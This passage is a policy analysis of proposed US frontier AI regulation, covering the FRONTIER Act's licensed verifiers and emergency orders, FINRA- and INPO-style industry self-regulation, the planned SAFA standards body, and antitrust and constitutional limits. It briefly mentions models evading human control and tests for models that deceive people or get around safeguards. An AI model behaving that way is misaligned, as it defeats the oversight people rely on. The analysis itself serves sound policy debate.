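| Large frontier developer | Over three years, also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks; undergo an annual independent audit; register with the government |
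| Very large frontier developer | Over three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Retain a licensed IVO for continuous assessment |

A company's revenue and spending include those of its affiliates, so a technology group's advertising income counts towards the revenue threshold. A company must exceed both thresholds to enter the top tier, so a laboratory with rich investors could spend $30 billion on AI in three years and still escape it if its revenue was only $4 billion. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If cheaper methods allowed a smaller company to build an equally dangerous model, Congress would have to change the law to bring that company under an IVO.

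In the annual audit, an auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own framework, while an IVO judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. Any competent outside firm can do the audit without a licence, provided that the firm and the developer have no financial interest in each other and the fee doesn't depend on the result. The IVO's assessment must also cover models that the developer uses only internally, which could give an executive exclusive access to the strongest abilities.

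"Good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. On a simple reading of the test, the expected loss is $10 billion, so the model would pass only if its expected benefits were worth more than that. Somebody has to estimate those benefits, and the developer will usually have the best figures and a strong incentive to be optimistic. Congress would have set the form of the test but left private verifiers, and the official who licenses them, to decide how much danger the public accepts. Hadfield's proposed standard for bioweapons, which allows no added risk from AI, gives them less discretion.

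The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It counts only harm caused in certain ways, such as by weapons assistance that isn't publicly available, an unsupervised cyber-attack, or a model evading human control. Lawful activity by the federal government doesn't count. A gradual build-up of power by a chief executive or a president would therefore mostly fall outside an IVO's work, unless it also created such a risk.

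To get a licence, an applicant must submit its tests and methods, a procedure for correcting faults, and a plan for keeping up with new technology. The Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate. Panels of experts on particular risks would advise on these decisions.

The rules on losing a licence are stricter than California's. The Under Secretary must revoke it if, for example, the IVO's methods have become obsolete or a model it verified turns out to lack adequate safeguards. In the latter case, the IVO can keep its licence only by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This rule resembles Bova and colleagues' vigilant incentive, and likewise works only if government finds out by other means that the IVO missed something. It may also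 encourage IVOs to protect themselves by recommending long lists of precautions.

A very large developer must give its IVO prompt access to unredacted records, staff, systems and any other information reasonably necessary for the work. The developer may impose security rules to protect trade secrets, but they must be narrowly tailored, and the IVO must describe any important limits in its report.

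The IVO reports at least every six months. It sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot negotiate the wording before the government sees it. The developer then has 14 days to explain how it will respond, and the IVO has seven more days to judge whether the response is adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send the IVO's opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. If new information overturns an earlier favourable finding, the IVO has seven days to file a further report. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time to check an IVO's findings.

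An IVO can't block a release or impose a penalty. If it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who can consider an emergency order. It may also report violations directly to the US Attorney General and to state attorneys general who have opted in, which gives it an alternative if the Commerce Department is too friendly with the industry. Courts can fine a developer up to $1 million a day for each violation, so a developer that refused access for a year could be fined up to $365 million.

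The verification section requires developers to describe their response to each of the IVO's recommendations, but doesn't itself penalise them for a poor response. Regulations would have to specify when corrective action becomes mandatory. However, a large developer violates the Act if it breaks a promise in its own framework, so developers have a reason to promise as little as the Under Secretary's minimum requirements allow. Much of the IVO's influence therefore depends on how demanding those requirements are.

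The 2025 version of SB 813 would have protected developers from lawsuits, whereas the FRONTIER Act protects the verifiers. Nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by its willful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The practical case for this is that few small organisations would examine a product that might cause billions of dollars in damage if one mistake could bankrupt them. But the California committee's argument that immunity takes away a reason to be careful applies here too, and the threat of losing its licence would have to deter an IVO from carelessness.

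The bill has few rules on how an IVO earns its money. The developer chooses and hires a licensed IVO. The bill's section on annual audits bans fees that depend on results, but its section on IVOs doesn't. The Under Secretary would write rules on conflicts of interest and make IVOs disclose their funding. Those rules could presumably include a similar ban, but an IVO would still want to keep its client.

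Congress would also have the Government Accountability Office, its own auditor, report every year on the market for IVOs. The office would count the licensed IVOs, assess whether they could meet demand, look for barriers to new entrants and judge how independent they were of the AI industry. These reports matter because the duty to hire an IVO starts a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with room for a client. An administration that disliked the scheme could therefore delay it by licensing nobody, and if only one applicant qualified, every very large developer would have to hire it.

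The bill had not become law by December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was referred to two House committees the day it was introduced. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the bill's sponsors were rewriting it in late November, and Trahan had released a new summary on 19 November but not the full text. The summary changes how the bill would treat stricter state laws. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law as of 2 December. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

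### How close each text comes to a regulatory market

The table compares both versions of SB 813 with the two kinds of outside review in the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July 2026.

| | SB 813, March 2025 | SB 813, enacted 2026 | FRONTIER Act: annual audit | FRONTIER Act: IVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory? | No | No | Yes, for large developers | Yes, for very large developers |
| Who designates the verifier? | Attorney General | Government Operations Agency | Nobody; the developer picks a competent firm | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
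| Who pays? | Companies seeking certification | The company under assessment; fee can't depend on the result | The developer; fee can't depend on the result | The developer; details left to regulations |
| What may the verifier see? | Whatever its own plan requires of developers | Whatever the company agrees to show | All reasonably necessary information, under the developer's security rules | All reasonably necessary information; must report any important limits |
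| Legal effect of the finding | Defence against most injury and damage claims | An audit counts as evidence in a lawsuit | May reveal violations that courts can fine | Can trigger a referral for an emergency order; no direct power to block a model |

California's enacted law is the least like Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market. It sets no outcome and requires no one to hire a verifier, so it amounts to official recognition for a group of consultants. The 2025 version was closer to a market, because private bodies would have written standards and competed to apply them. But it set no measurable outcome, so those bodies could have competed by being lenient, and their clients would still have received immunity.

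Illinois's annual audits and the audits in the FRONTIER Act guarantee demand for private verifiers, which California's law doesn't. The federal audits are closer to ordinary auditing than to regulation, because the auditor needs no licence and checks whether a developer has kept its own promises.

The FRONTIER Act's rules for independent verification organisations (IVOs) come closest to Hadfield and Clark's proposal for private regulators. Government would license these private bodies, the largest developers would have to hire one, and an IVO could lose its licence if models it had verified proved unsafe. Unlike the regulators Hadfield and Clark propose, IVOs could not punish developers. The test they apply is also much harder to measure than a rate of car crashes, and they would depend for business on the few companies that exceed the bill's highest thresholds.

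## An industry body writes the rules under public supervision

A supervised industry body regulates its own members, who fund it and help run it, while a public agency can overrule it. Every company in the industry has to join, so a developer couldn't choose a lenient regulator, as it might if several licensed regulators competed. But this gives most of the day-to-day power over the industry to a single organisation that the industry helps run.

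People who propose this for AI usually have in mind FINRA, the industry body that regulates American securities brokers. The nuclear power industry offers a second model, which relies on inspection by peers and the fear of looking bad in front of them.

### How FINRA works

The idea goes back to the Depression. Two senators urged President Franklin Roosevelt to put the banks under government control, but he refused (Gruver 2026, *FDR's lesson for AI regulation*). The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 instead let market participants police themselves under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a public agency. FINRA was formed in 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated its members.

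Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join a registered association, and FINRA is the only one. A broker that FINRA expels must therefore stop doing that business. FINRA has more than 3,200 member firms, according to its chief executive, Robert Cook, and their fees fund the organisation. Its board has more public representatives than industry representatives.

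FINRA normally can't put a rule into effect by itself. Its staff draft the rule, its board approves it, and FINRA files it with the SEC, which invites public comment and decides whether the rule fits the securities laws. The SEC can also change FINRA's existing rules on its own initiative. In an interview with Le360 (2026) about the AI proposals, law professor Andrew Tuch stressed that everything governing FINRA has come either from Congress or from work that the SEC supervised.

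FINRA also disciplines firms under SEC supervision. Suppose a brokerage charges its customers a fee it never disclosed. FINRA's enforcement staff can demand records and testimony, then bring charges before a panel of one FINRA hearing officer and two other people, usually from the industry. The panel can fine, suspend or expel the firm. The firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, which can cancel or reduce the penalty, and finally to a federal court.

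The SEC's control has grown over the decades, which the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the federalisation of self-regulation. By this it means that FINRA keeps its expertise and does the daily work, but the SEC increasingly determines the rules and reviews the decisions. Cato thinks some of this is justified because FINRA can fine firms and shut them out of the market, which goes far beyond publishing good practice.

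### What FINRA has achieved

FINRA's worst failures were also failures of the SEC, the public regulator. Allen Stanford sold about $7 billion of fraudulent certificates of deposit through a Texas brokerage that FINRA supervised. In 2009 a committee of FINRA's own board found that it had received credible warnings about the certificates between 2003 and 2005 and had not followed them up properly. The SEC's staff had suspected Stanford since 1997.

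Critics also point to FINRA's falling penalties. The Wealth Advisor reported that FINRA's enforcement fell to a historic low, with fines in one year at about half their 2016 level. FINRA said its earlier work had left fewer bad actors. Senator Elizabeth Warren replied that the SEC's enforcement had held steady over the same period. Neither argument is strong evidence, since fines would fall whether brokers behaved better or FINRA stopped looking for violations, and the SEC polices many firms other than brokers.

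Other evidence suggests that FINRA has been moving closer to its members. InvestmentNews' *FINRA remains under pressure* (2026) reports that FINRA made the enforcement process somewhat easier for brokers and announced a $100 million rebate to them. Financial Advisor's *Critics Slam Finra's Industry Tilt At House Hearing* (2026) reports that investor advocates complained of an "industry-first" posture at a congressional hearing in March 2026. But the witnesses did not generally want to abolish FINRA. ThinkAdvisor (2026) found broad agreement among them that it should stay independent and that the SEC should watch it more closely.

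FINRA (2026) argues that a gentler approach is part of the purpose of self-regulation, because a body that knows the industry can spot a growing problem, explain it to members and have them fix it before anyone needs punishing. This is plausible where mistakes are common and small. But success is hard to demonstrate, because outsiders see few penalties whether the body resolves problems quietly or does nothing. No large group of American brokers works outside FINRA, so there is also no group to compare its members with.

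### Inspection by other nuclear operators

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of that year the companies that ran American nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The companies had a strong common interest because the public would judge them all by the next accident. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on the institute *Hostages of Each Other*. Saule Omarova, a legal scholar who studied other industries for lessons on self-regulation in finance, calls an industry in this position a "community of fate."

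All the operators belong to INPO and pay for it. Roughly every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies' plants spends a couple of weeks at each site, watching people work and comparing what they do with the institute's standards. The team rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. INPO keeps its reports from the public, which encourages workers to admit mistakes, but the chief executives meet every year and learn how each of their plants' ratings compares with the others. A bad rating can therefore embarrass an operator, and it can also cost the operator money because the industry's mutual insurer takes the ratings into account.

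The plants have improved greatly since then. In 1980 American reactors generated about 56% of the electricity they could have produced by running constantly at full power, and since the early 2000s the figure has been around 90%. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the public regulator, also became stricter after Three Mile Island, and owners had commercial reasons to keep their reactors running.

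Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, best illustrates how INPO depends on the NRC. INPO criticised its management for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then condemned the owner's leadership in a letter to the company, and other utilities added pressure, which helped to force out the top executives. Both bodies can also miss a danger. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, damage that both INPO and the NRC had missed in their inspections.

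INPO is a closer match for frontier AI than FINRA is because it has few members, and an AI disaster could likewise discredit every developer. But in INPO's early years most utilities were local monopolies that didn't compete for customers, so they lost nothing by teaching each other. AI companies compete for the same customers and researchers, and an inspector from a rival would learn trade secrets. Because INPO's ratings are confidential, the public also has to take the industry's word. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO reports from a campaign group that had requested them.

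### The proposals of 2026

The current debate started on 14 July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. In it, he asks the United States to create a standards body modeled on FINRA and overseen by the federal government. Industry would probably provide most of the money, because the body would have to hire world-class staff and buy enough computing power to test the largest models. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download.

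The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model. At first, developers would volunteer such models for review up to 30 days before release. The tests would cover cyber-attacks, biological threats and other serious dangers, as well as signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Developers would initially help design the tests, which the body would update perhaps every three months. Later, the body would write its own tests and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

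Once the testing method had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass the tests before anyone could deploy it in the American market. This would go beyond FINRA's role, since FINRA decides which firms may trade but doesn't test each new product. Hassabis adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger were serious enough. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) covers that power as prominently as the screening of models. The plan doesn't specify the supervising agency, who would appoint the board or what the penalties would be.

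Three days later Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering something similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC, according to the report, which Claims Journal carried as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, and Trump had not yet seen it. Bloomberg couldn't establish which tests the regulator would run, who would pay for it or what the SEC would do.

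The administration had a practical reason to want a fixed procedure. In June it had used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its newest models and pressed OpenAI to change its next one before release. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that informal negotiations ended both restrictions and that neither the developers nor, apparently, the government thought this improvised approach was working.

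The plan stalled anyway. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, attributes this to opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House had got as far as drafting an executive order. It then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to find an industry consensus before the government became involved, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*.

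CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that in mid-September OpenAI confirmed it was already working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea. By late September the companies had provisionally named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they had wanted federal oversight but now planned to go ahead without it. Stan found no account of how SAFA would enforce its standards.

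SAFA would write guidelines for reporting incidents, decide what qualifications auditors need, and support outside organisations that test models before release. It would also define what the companies' existing voluntary safety promises mean in practice. The working group disagreed about whether SAFA should run tests itself. Some members thought the government's testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, lacked the resources to examine frontier models thoroughly.

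None of the three plans had produced a working regulator by early December 2026. No statute backed Hassabis's plan, and no established news outlet had reported that SAFA had launched. The administration had turned to the White House accord, a set of voluntary promises by AI companies about internal controls and outside audits. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) describes a meeting on 3 December to set dates for carrying out these promises.

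A law had become more likely by then, since Democrats had won both chambers of Congress and would take control in January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei (2026) called for legislation on risk assessment, testing and the pace of development. Although Anthropic is one of SAFA's three sponsors, he also warned that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

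### Why let the industry pay?

Few experts can test a frontier model well, and most of them work for AI companies. The main US federal pay scale stops below $200,000 a year, while leading developers pay their researchers several times that. An industry-funded body could match more of those salaries and buy computing time without waiting for Congress to approve the money. It could also revise a test within weeks of discovering a new danger. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argues that an industry body might suit AI mainly because it could act quickly, although the newspaper had published a call to abolish such bodies a year earlier.

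Compulsory membership could also solve a problem that no developer can solve alone. A company that spends an extra month on safety tests loses ground to rivals that don't, but none falls behind if all of them must spend the month. An article in Lawfare treats this collective action problem as central to AI risk and argues that federally supervised self-regulation is a tested way to deal with it. That argument supports a body that every frontier developer has to obey, but gives much less support to SAFA because Meta could ignore it.

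Gruver also argues that American capital markets have flourished under self-regulation while Europe's have struggled under government mandates, and that consumers would avoid AI from companies outside a self-regulatory body just as investors avoid brokers outside FINRA. Neither comparison is strong. European and American markets differ in many other ways, such as how people save for retirement. Federal law already keeps almost all brokers outside FINRA from dealing with investors, so investors don't need to avoid them.

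Graham Steele, a former assistant Treasury secretary now at the Roosevelt Institute, draws a different lesson from finance. He believes industry self-regulation can play a minor role within wider public regulation but can't replace it (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*). FINRA enforces laws that Congress has built up over nearly a century, including fraud laws that would bind brokers even without FINRA. An AI body would start with almost no such federal law. It would have to decide what counts as safe as well as check whether developers comply, and its members would have a large stake in that decision.

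Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, goes further and finds "little evidence" that FINRA oversees brokers adequately even with the SEC supervising it, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart. By that reasoning, an AI version without a public agency would be even weaker. Supporters of a supervised body can answer that Congress could write the basic duties first and leave the technical detail to the industry. That answer works for Hassabis's plan, which asks for federal oversight, but not for SAFA as its sponsors now intend to run it.

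An industry body's independence also depends on who funds it. FINRA has thousands of members, so it can usually offend one of them without endangering its budget, although the largest firms pay much more than the rest. If five AI developers funded a body equally, each would supply a fifth of its budget. If membership were voluntary, a developer could threaten to leave and take away money the body needs for its laboratory and staff.

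In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy accept that a FINRA-like body could be reasonable but think its design will decide whether it works. Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi advised the government's standards institute on AI. The three compare evaluators paid by the companies they evaluate to the credit rating agencies before 2008. They are not fully reassured by a board with a majority of public representatives, like FINRA's, because those representatives can develop conflicts of interest over time.

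They propose separating three jobs, in structure and in funding, from the start: deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean, building the testing equipment, and evaluating the models. AI companies should not fund the first job. They could instead pay for testing tools that all evaluators share, perhaps through an existing engineering group such as MLCommons. Industry would still cover much of the expense, since large-scale tests need a lot of computing power, but its money would have less influence over what counts as safe.

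Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy also raise problems that FINRA has never had to face. A test might reveal that a model can break into military networks, which would make the result a national secret. Because the body would have early access to every leading model, it would become a prime target for foreign spies. It could also turn into an extension of the intelligence agencies, without their legal safeguards, if it worked too closely with them. But if it kept too far away, it might leave dangerous abilities unexamined, and the government could first learn of them from an adversary.

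They also want guaranteed access to models. Developers currently grant it release by release, under confidentiality agreements, so an evaluator sees only what a company agrees to show. Problems with measurement are harder to fix by law. Tests become too easy as models improve, results often come without an estimate of their uncertainty, and a certificate for one version is weak evidence about the next. A requirement to pass would be only as good as the tests, which is a reason for Hassabis's plan to begin with voluntary reviews. Foreign governments might also hesitate to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards.

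### A safety body or a cartel?

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but questions "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting," CNA reported. A company that helps write a test can prepare for it early and favour safeguards it has already built. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, also raised the prospect of an AI cartel and told companies worried about the pace to slow down by themselves.

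Hassabis's plan contains a partial answer. Any company whose model crossed the thresholds would join, smaller models would be exempt, and open-source developers would have representatives on the board. But the exemption would protect a company like Cohere only until its models were strong enough to threaten the leaders, and then it would have to pass tests that the leaders had helped to design. According to 李, early plans for SAFA have a similar problem. Meta and many open-source developers would probably escape the first round of evaluations but might also have little say when the founders wrote the standards.

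Sacks's alternative has its own weakness, because a company that slows down alone gives its rivals an advantage. But if the companies agree to slow down together, they may violate the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies can usually agree on common test methods without legal trouble, as they do in many industries. An agreement to delay new products is riskier, because customers lose the benefit of competition while it lasts.

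Good intentions don't excuse an agreement between competitors to limit competition. In the 1970s a society of American engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), because the Sherman Act doesn't let competitors decide that competition is unsafe. Three AI companies that agreed to hold back their next models would face much the same objection, although a court might be more lenient toward a narrow agreement on a specific danger.

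Public supervision can protect an industry body's rules from antitrust law, as two cases about the New York Stock Exchange show. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to two Texas dealers without giving the dealers a hearing. The Supreme Court let the dealers sue, partly because the SEC had no power to review the order. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the court upheld the exchange's fixed commission rates, which would ordinarily be price-fixing, because Congress had given the SEC authority over them and the SEC was using it.

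SAFA would be closer to the exchange in *Silver*, because no agency would review its decisions. If it refused to certify an auditor, or set a standard that only its founders could meet, the excluded company could sue. Le360 therefore concludes that even an industry-led body would need legal backing. Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers can coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), answered that he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new rules, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). He warned that this could look like "moat digging", an attempt to keep rivals out.

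An antitrust waiver could cover safety tests and incident reports while leaving agreements on prices and customers illegal. Coordinated slowdowns are harder to exempt, because a delay that gives researchers time to fix a model also protects the leading companies' sales. A public agency could limit this danger by approving each slowdown, setting its length and applying it to every developer above the threshold.

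### How much public power can a private body hold?

The US Constitution would limit any American law that made an industry body's rules compulsory. It gives lawmaking power to Congress and executive power to the President. Courts have concluded that a private organisation may help a public agency govern but may not govern other people on its own authority. Lawyers call this the private nondelegation doctrine.

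In the leading case, *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court considered a 1935 law that let the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal, together with representatives of more than half the miners, set maximum working hours for the whole industry. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the majority could bind competitors whose interests might be opposed to theirs. A law that let Google, OpenAI and Anthropic write binding rules for Meta and Cohere would have the same fault.

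Congress then passed a new law under which boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices and a public commission could approve, reject or alter them. The Supreme Court upheld this version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) because the industry boards worked under the commission's authority. FINRA relies on the same principle, working under the SEC's authority.

Horse racing shows how much authority the public agency needs. In 2020 Congress gave a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, the job of writing national rules on doping and track safety under FTC oversight. The FTC could only check whether a proposed rule was consistent with the law. In 2022 a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, held that the FTC had too little authority because it couldn't reject a rule merely for being bad policy. Congress responded within weeks by letting the FTC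 cancel, add to or modify the rules.

The courts then divided over enforcement. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit accepted the new system for writing rules but objected that the private authority could investigate, punish and sue people before the FTC had any say. The Sixth and Eighth Circuits upheld the system, reasoning that the FTC could use its new power over the rules to also control enforcement. In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside the Fifth and Eighth Circuits' decisions without resolving the disagreement, and told those courts to reconsider in light of *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. That ruling had just allowed the Federal Communications Commission to rely on a private company's financial estimates because the commission kept the final decision.

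FINRA has also faced a legal challenge, from a brokerage called Alpine Securities. FINRA accused Alpine of violating an earlier order and tried to expel it through a fast procedure in which expulsion takes effect before the SEC reviews it. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that this was probably unconstitutional and barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The ruling was preliminary. It let FINRA continue its proceedings against Alpine and did not decide whether FINRA's structure as a whole was lawful.

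The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025. In May 2026, InvestmentNews wrote that FINRA had fended off the lawsuit's questions about its legitimacy, although some members of Congress still questioned its right to exist. In December 2026, Ramzanali and Lenhart wrote that the courts had narrowly tied FINRA's legitimacy to SEC supervision.

A purely voluntary SAFA would avoid this problem, since its members would bind only themselves. Hassabis's plan would face it where a model must pass the body's tests to enter the American market. A law could solve the problem for the body's rules by giving an agency full power to rewrite them, but refusals to approve a model are harder to deal with. If *Alpine* applied to a ban on a model, the ban might have to wait for the agency's review, and a model already in use could cause harm in the meantime. Congress could avoid this delay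 by having the industry body report the danger and the agency issue the order itself, much as the FRONTIER Act would do with its private verifiers. The agency would then need enough experts to judge the report within hours, but a shortage of such experts in government is one of the main reasons for proposing an industry body.

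## A public authority with limits on its power

The private schemes described so far all rely on the state at some point. Hadfield and Clark's regulators need a government licence, and courts uphold FINRA's rules because the SEC can change them. Supporters of a public authority conclude that the state should make the final decisions. They would deal with the danger of a powerful agency by limiting its powers in law instead of handing those powers to private bodies.

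### Why the state should decide

Only a state can force a company to hand over its records and send an executive to prison for defying an order. Even FINRA's power to expel a broker depends on federal law. A private verifier that catches a developer hiding test results can refuse to approve the model or report the developer, but a public authority must then act.

A public authority also answers to people outside the industry. Voters can remove the president who appointed its head, while nobody outside SAFA's member companies could vote out its leaders. American government bodies must also obey constitutional rules that mostly don't bind private ones. If an agency punishes a developer for criticising it, the developer can sue for a violation of free speech, but it usually couldn't bring that claim against a voluntary industry body.

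Elections are a crude check on a president's power, because voters judge a president on hundreds of issues at once. An AI agency would also give new power to a president who already commands the armed forces. But governments without a dedicated AI law still have other powers, such as the export controls that the Trump administration used against Anthropic. A law that sets out when and how officials may stop a model could reduce their arbitrary power.

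### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, sets out such a power in detail. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order could be narrow, such as one that cuts off anonymous users from a model's hacking abilities without affecting other customers. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

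The Secretary could start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first. If the danger was too imminent for that, the Secretary would have to explain why in writing. The developer would then have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide.

Suppose a developer receives a provisional order on 1 March and asks for a hearing the same day. The Secretary must decide by 31 March. If the decision comes that day, the order lapses on 7 April unless a final order has replaced it. If the developer never asks for a hearing, the provisional order lapses on 15 April, after 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it.

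A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons, which would stop a Secretary from banning a model on a hunch and give judges something to examine. But the bill defines the danger loosely. "Imminent" covers any "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and the bill sets no limit on how far off an "impending" risk can be. The Secretary must attach a technical assessment only if the department has published methods for making one, so the department can avoid the requirement by not publishing any. The Secretary must also consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, but can ignore the advice.

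The time limits prevent a temporary ban from becoming permanent through neglect. They also discourage delay by the Secretary, who can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in force and can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts. However, the bill doesn't limit the number of renewals. A final order with four renewals could keep a model off the market for 450 days, long enough for rivals to overtake it. Each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts, which makes a pretext harder to maintain but doesn't rule it out.

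At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and share all the information behind it. Putting the burden of proof on the Secretary matters because no developer could prove that its model will never cause a disaster. But the Secretary, or a hearing officer the Secretary chooses, also decides whether the evidence is adequate. A court would be more independent, but it could overturn a final order only if the order was unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. A judge who would have decided differently might still have to uphold it.

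The largest gap is in court review. Developers could challenge a final order only in the federal trial court in Washington, which would have to set a timetable within 10 days of the lawsuit. The order would stay in force during the case unless the judge decided otherwise. No court could review a provisional order until a final order had followed it. A Secretary who favoured one company could therefore use a provisional order to block a rival's launch for 45 days and then let the order lapse, and under the bill's wording no court would ever judge whether it was justified.

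The bill makes an exception for claims that section 8, or the Secretary's authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. A developer who accepts that the power is lawful but complains that the Secretary used it to punish a critic doesn't clearly fit that exception, although judges might interpret it broadly enough to include the claim. The best defence of the delay is that suspending an order too early could allow the release of a model that nobody can recall. That is a reason to keep the order in force during a lawsuit, but not a reason to stop a court from hearing the case.

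Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days and a report every six months. The public would see only final orders, renewals and rescissions, so Congress would be the main outside check during a provisional order. Congress might expose a Secretary who halted models from only one company, but committees led by the president's party could choose not to investigate.

Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An order that used export controls for that purpose would be unenforceable. But an official could avoid the rule by giving another reason, such as trade policy or an unreliable supplier.

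These limits do much more to stop a Secretary from acting too readily than from protecting a friendly developer by doing nothing. The Secretary needn't act on an IVO's referral, and the reports to Congress don't have to list ignored referrals. State attorneys general who opt in would also receive the referrals and could raise the alarm, but they couldn't stop the model.

### One national rule or fifty

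Section 9 would prevent states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports or the disclosure of catastrophic risks. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, the section is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States could still enforce general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, protect children and set conditions on the AI they buy.

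Developers reasonably object to separate state rules. They sell the same model everywhere, so the strictest large state can set the rules for people who had no vote there. Even similar laws set different deadlines. California generally gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York gives 72 hours. If more states pass such laws, engineers dealing with an emergency could face many forms with different definitions and deadlines. Large companies can pay lawyers to handle this more easily than small ones can.

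Few states have frontier-safety laws, and New York revised its own to follow California's more closely, so the fifty conflicting systems some people predict don't exist today. States also acted while Congress passed nothing comparable. Most importantly, state officials answer to their own voters, so a president who told federal officials to leave a friendly company alone couldn't give the same instruction to California's attorney general.

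Section 9 could also remove state protections before federal ones replace them. It has no delayed effective date, whereas large developers would have a year to publish a safety framework and arrange their first audit. Some developers would never face an equivalent federal duty. If a company had crossed the computing threshold but spent only $900 million on AI over three years, federal law would not require it to have an annual audit, and no state could require one.

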